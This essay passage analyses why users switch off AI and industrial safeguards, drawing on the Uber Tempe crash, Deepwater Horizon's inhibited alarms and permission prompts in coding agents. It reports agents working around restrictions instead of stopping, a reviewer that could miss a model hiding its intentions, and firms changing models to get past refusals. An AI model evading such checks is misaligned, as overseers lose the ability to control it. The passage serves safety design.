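of the total. If a filter catches 99% of harm but users switch it off in 30% of uses, it stops 69%. If a more lenient filter catches 90% and users switch it off in 3% of uses, it stops 87%. The strict filter would be the better one only if users switched it off in less than about 12% of uses.

A filter that already catches 90% of harm can catch at most the remaining 10% by being stricter, so even moderate disuse cancels the gain. A weak filter has more room to improve. If being stricter raises its catch rate from 30% to 60%, the change is worthwhile even if a third of users stop using it, because the filter still stops 40% of harm overall.

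### Whether the people who leave are the ones who pose the risk

This calculation assumes that harm is spread evenly across all uses. If the 30% of uses without the strict filter involve only 5% of the potential harm, the strict filter stops 94% of the total, which is more than the lenient one can stop. If those uses involve 60% of the harm, the strict filter stops only 40%.

How much protection is lost when users abandon a safeguard depends largely on what the safeguard is for. An honest biologist who leaves a chatbot because of its misuse filter posed almost no risk of misuse, and the filter still blocks the attackers who stay. Attackers may leave too, but that is a success if every alternative would help them less. With accidents, the danger comes from the activity itself, so it remains when users avoid the safeguard. People who let an agent run hundreds of commands a night have the most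 reason to switch off its approval prompts, and they also give it the most chances to delete something important.

Users can't switch off a filter that runs on a company's own servers, so they can avoid it only by moving to another product, if one is good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe users who turn off checks because of interruptions, but neither says what share of users do this or how that share changes with the number of interruptions, so it is uncertain how quickly disuse grows. When a safeguard is switched off or avoided, others may remain in place. But people may also be worse off than if it had never existed, because they rely on it without knowing that it is off.

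### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It discarded its record of her movements with each change, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

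The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber said it had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to take over during the delay, but the car didn't warn them when the delay began. When it ended, the software still didn't brake hard, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its designers had allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a crash, not if it would just make one less severe.

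In addition to the pause, the software limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking under this limit as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, while applying the full permitted braking force at once would have reduced it to about 17 mph.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber's reason, according to Fortune's (2018) report of the NTSB's preliminary findings, was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report's explanation is more technical: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. So the disabled Volvo system, unlike the pause, is not a clear example of a company weakening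 a safeguard to avoid false alarms. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the driver was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement of cause does not name the pause. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be reasonable in a system still under development, but found that disabling Volvo's braking and ruling out hard braking in unavoidable crashes had both made testing on public roads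 riskier.

After the crash, Uber shortened the pause in steps, checked the effect, and then removed it. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, and the pause may have been more useful at the higher speed. Even so, Uber could have run the same step-by-step test before the fatal crash.

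### The silenced alarms on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) cites testimony from the rig's chief electronics technician that the crew routinely set some detectors to "inhibited" so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at night. PBS reported the testimony that the alarm had been inhibited for a year. An inhibited detector still showed gas on the bridge's control panel but did not set off the general alarm, according to gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*.

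Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed the testimony. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company released statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and part of an April inspection report that had found no inhibited gas detectors except those under maintenance. The Coast Guard wrote in its summary that a number of detectors were bypassed or inoperable at the time of the explosions, but in its conclusions only that they may have been.

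The crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown on a drill-floor control panel, because opening the panel's doors was enough to trigger it falsely. Air pressure kept flammable gas out of the panel, and the shutdown cut the panel's power if that pressure dropped. A colleague told one witness that the shutdown had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same.

The disaster began when the crew lost control of the well, and investigators couldn't establish what ignited the gas. They did not conclude that the silenced alarms or the bypassed panel caused the disaster. Several gas alarms did reach the bridge, but the officer on watch had no training in when to shut down the engines and left them running. An immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions near the engines, but it could also have let the rig drift and damage its connection to the well. The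 U.S. Coast Guard treated the bypasses as signs of a poor safety culture, which it said had contributed to the disaster.

The case is therefore good evidence that people silence alarms that keep waking them, but much weaker evidence that doing so caused deaths. We also cannot infer from the two accidents how often weakened safeguards lead to harm, because investigators rarely examine a silenced alarm when nothing has gone wrong.

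### Users who skip the checks

Claude Code has a setting that turns off every permission prompt, and Codex has a similar one called Full Access. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts make users less secure because some switch to Full Access and others approve commands they don't understand. Some users also write exceptions that are far too broad. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox without approval. A Python program can do almost anything on a computer, so this is close to having no safeguard, though users may still think they have one.

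In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), said this happened most often in Full Access mode without the sandbox or Auto-review. In these cases, the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. The missing safeguards may have contributed to the deletions, but people who choose Full Access may also give the agent longer and riskier tasks, so switching the safeguards on might not have prevented every deletion.

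Auto mode and Auto-review are meant to win these users back. OpenAI says Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode, and that Auto-review accounted for most of its staff's use of the Codex desktop app by the end of April. Whether this made the staff safer depends on which mode they used before. Anthropic similarly considers auto mode a substantial improvement on having no prompts but arguably a step backwards from careful review of every action.

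Suppose a careful reviewer would stop 95% of dangerous actions and the classifier stops 83%. A user who switches from careful review to the classifier loses 12 percentage points of protection, while a user who had no check gains 83. If their work is equally risky, switching improves safety overall as long as more than about one in eight of the people who switch had no check before. The paid testers in Anthropic's separate August experiment, described earlier, stopped far less than 95%, so the true break-even share is probably lower.

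### Security firms that change models

Professionals who can't switch off a filter may change models instead, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July break-in. Claude Opus and Fable had largely refused to help, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). The same month, 15 security vendors formed the Agentic SOC Alliance, which proposes keeping a security team's data and rules separate from the AI model so that the team can replace a model that refuses a task.

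A firm might want several models even if none of them ever refused. TechTarget also reports tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which no single model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and different models found largely different ones. The companies quoted sell security products, so they gain from presenting flexibility as a necessity.

A misuse filter still stops the attackers who remain after defenders switch to unfiltered models, but the switch does harm in other ways. Defenders may get a weaker model, and the company loses their reports of mistaken blocks, which it could have used to narrow the filter. The defenders' business also helps pay for tools that make unfiltered models easier to use, including for attackers.

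### The reviewer that OpenAI withdrew after four days

A safeguard's own developers sometimes relax it. OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program on 9 July 2026 (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.144.0*, 2026). Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* reports that this version included new instructions for the automatic reviewer, which then mistook ordinary work for attacks. For example, when programmers uploaded code to their own private repositories, the reviewer treated it as data theft. On 13 July, OpenAI released version 0.144.2, which restored the previous review policy "after rolling back a prompting regression", according to the release note Vaughan quotes.

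OpenAI presented the change as a repair, since a "regression" is a fault that an update introduces. In the quoted note, OpenAI doesn't mention complaints or false alarms, and it may have found the problem in its own monitoring. Vaughan describes the new instructions as an attempt to detect dangerous actions better, but nobody has published how many more dangerous actions the reviewer caught or how many harmless ones it blocked. So we can't tell how much protection, if any, OpenAI gave up.

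Acting quickly was probably right in any case, because people who switch off a safeguard during a run of false alarms may never switch it back on. If four days of false alarms drove 2.5% of users to Full Access for good, the loss over the following year would average about nine days of protection per user. Turning the reviewer off for everyone during those four days would have removed only four days of protection per user.

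### Agents that work around safeguards

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their agents had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Trębacz and colleagues give a plausible reason, which is that training an agent to complete the user's task pushes it to treat an approval step as another obstacle. False alarms may add to this pressure, since an agent that is repeatedly blocked by mistake can often finish its task only by finding another way.

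Making the safeguard more lenient is a poor remedy here. A user may have good reasons, and the right, to switch off a check on their own computer, but an agent has no such right, so the controls need to be out of its reach. Under auto mode's rules, for instance, the classifier should block an agent that tries to disable logging or change its own permissions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

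### When disuse is a poor reason to relax

Some safeguards should not be optional, particularly when the people they annoy are not the people they protect. Uber wanted to avoid needless hard braking, but the risk of braking too little fell on people outside the car, such as Herzberg. If people are bypassing a safeguard that protects outsiders, its designers should first try to make it harder to bypass. Where the user bears nearly all the risk, as with an agent working on someone's private files, the user's preference should count for much more.

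The number of complaints is also a poor measure of harm. Vaughan counts at least ten substantial reports of false alarms in Codex between April and July 2026, mostly about a separate cybersecurity filter. We can't calculate a false-positive rate from these reports without knowing how many harmless requests the filter handled. Misses can cause complaints too, as the deleted files did, but only when the victims know what happened, so a company that relies on complaints will hear far more about false alarms than about misses.

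Relaxing a safeguard under pressure also rewards the loudest users. Programmers can report a fault publicly on GitHub, where others will see it and add their own examples, but a biology teacher with the same problem may just stop using the product. Attackers can also complain, and may describe themselves as researchers.

But ignoring all pressure would be a mistake, because complaints are sometimes the first sign that a safeguard is broken. A company can use them to decide where to look, then measure the problem by reviewing a random sample of blocks and counting how many people have switched the safeguard off, including those who never complain. It could also announce in advance what results would lead it to relax or tighten the safeguard, so that the decision depends less on who is complaining at the time.

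### Rules for a legitimate override

Even a good safeguard will sometimes block something urgent and harmless. If there is no official override, people will find a workaround, which is likely to be broader and last longer than an override would. The rules for an override can depend on who would be harmed if using it turned out to be a mistake.

| Who could be harmed | Who may override | How long it lasts | Who checks the record |
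|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user | The user | One task | The user |
| Colleagues or customers | The user and a second person | A few hours | The security team |
| The public | Someone independent of the project | One action, if at all | An outside reviewer |

Having a second person approve an override matters because the person who wants it usually has a deadline. On Deepwater Horizon, the technician reported the inhibited alarm to supervisors, who replied that the orders were to keep it inhibited, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Requiring a supervisor's approval would have changed nothing there, so the approval has to come from someone who isn't responsible for the schedule.

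An override should also expire automatically. A crew that opens a control panel for half an hour a day needs to suspend the automatic cut-off for about 2% of the time. If the bypass is left on for five years, the crew also loses the cut-off's protection during the other 98%.

An exception to a safeguard should cover as little as possible. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any earlier rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket permission to run Python, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic admits that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete, so an overly broad exception may still carry over.

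When a safeguard is off, everyone who relies on it needs to know. In September 2009, an audit of Deepwater Horizon found that the fire and gas panel in the drilling cabin showed several faults and an override, which together made the system inoperable. The driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know about this.

A safeguard must not be able to block the process for overriding it. Vaughan cites a user who reported that false alarms blocked even the verification process for OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, which would have given them more lenient filters.

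A short delay can sometimes make an override unnecessary. In a forum thread, *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'*, someone who says they worked on the rig recalls that another rig gave the crew two minutes to acknowledge an alarm before it sounded everywhere, and that there was usually no reason to inhibit anything. The design is sensible because the alarm still sounds if nobody responds, but the delay has to be much shorter than the time left to act. Two minutes may be fine for smoke from a welding shop but too long in a blowout, and in Tempe the pause used up one of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash.

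Finally, the log should record who used the override, what it allowed, why they needed it, when it ended and whether any harm followed. Designers can then see which harmless actions the safeguard often blocks. If reviewers check 500 overrides of the same command and find no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. That may be low enough to stop asking about a command that restarts a test program, but not about one that deletes a customer's database.
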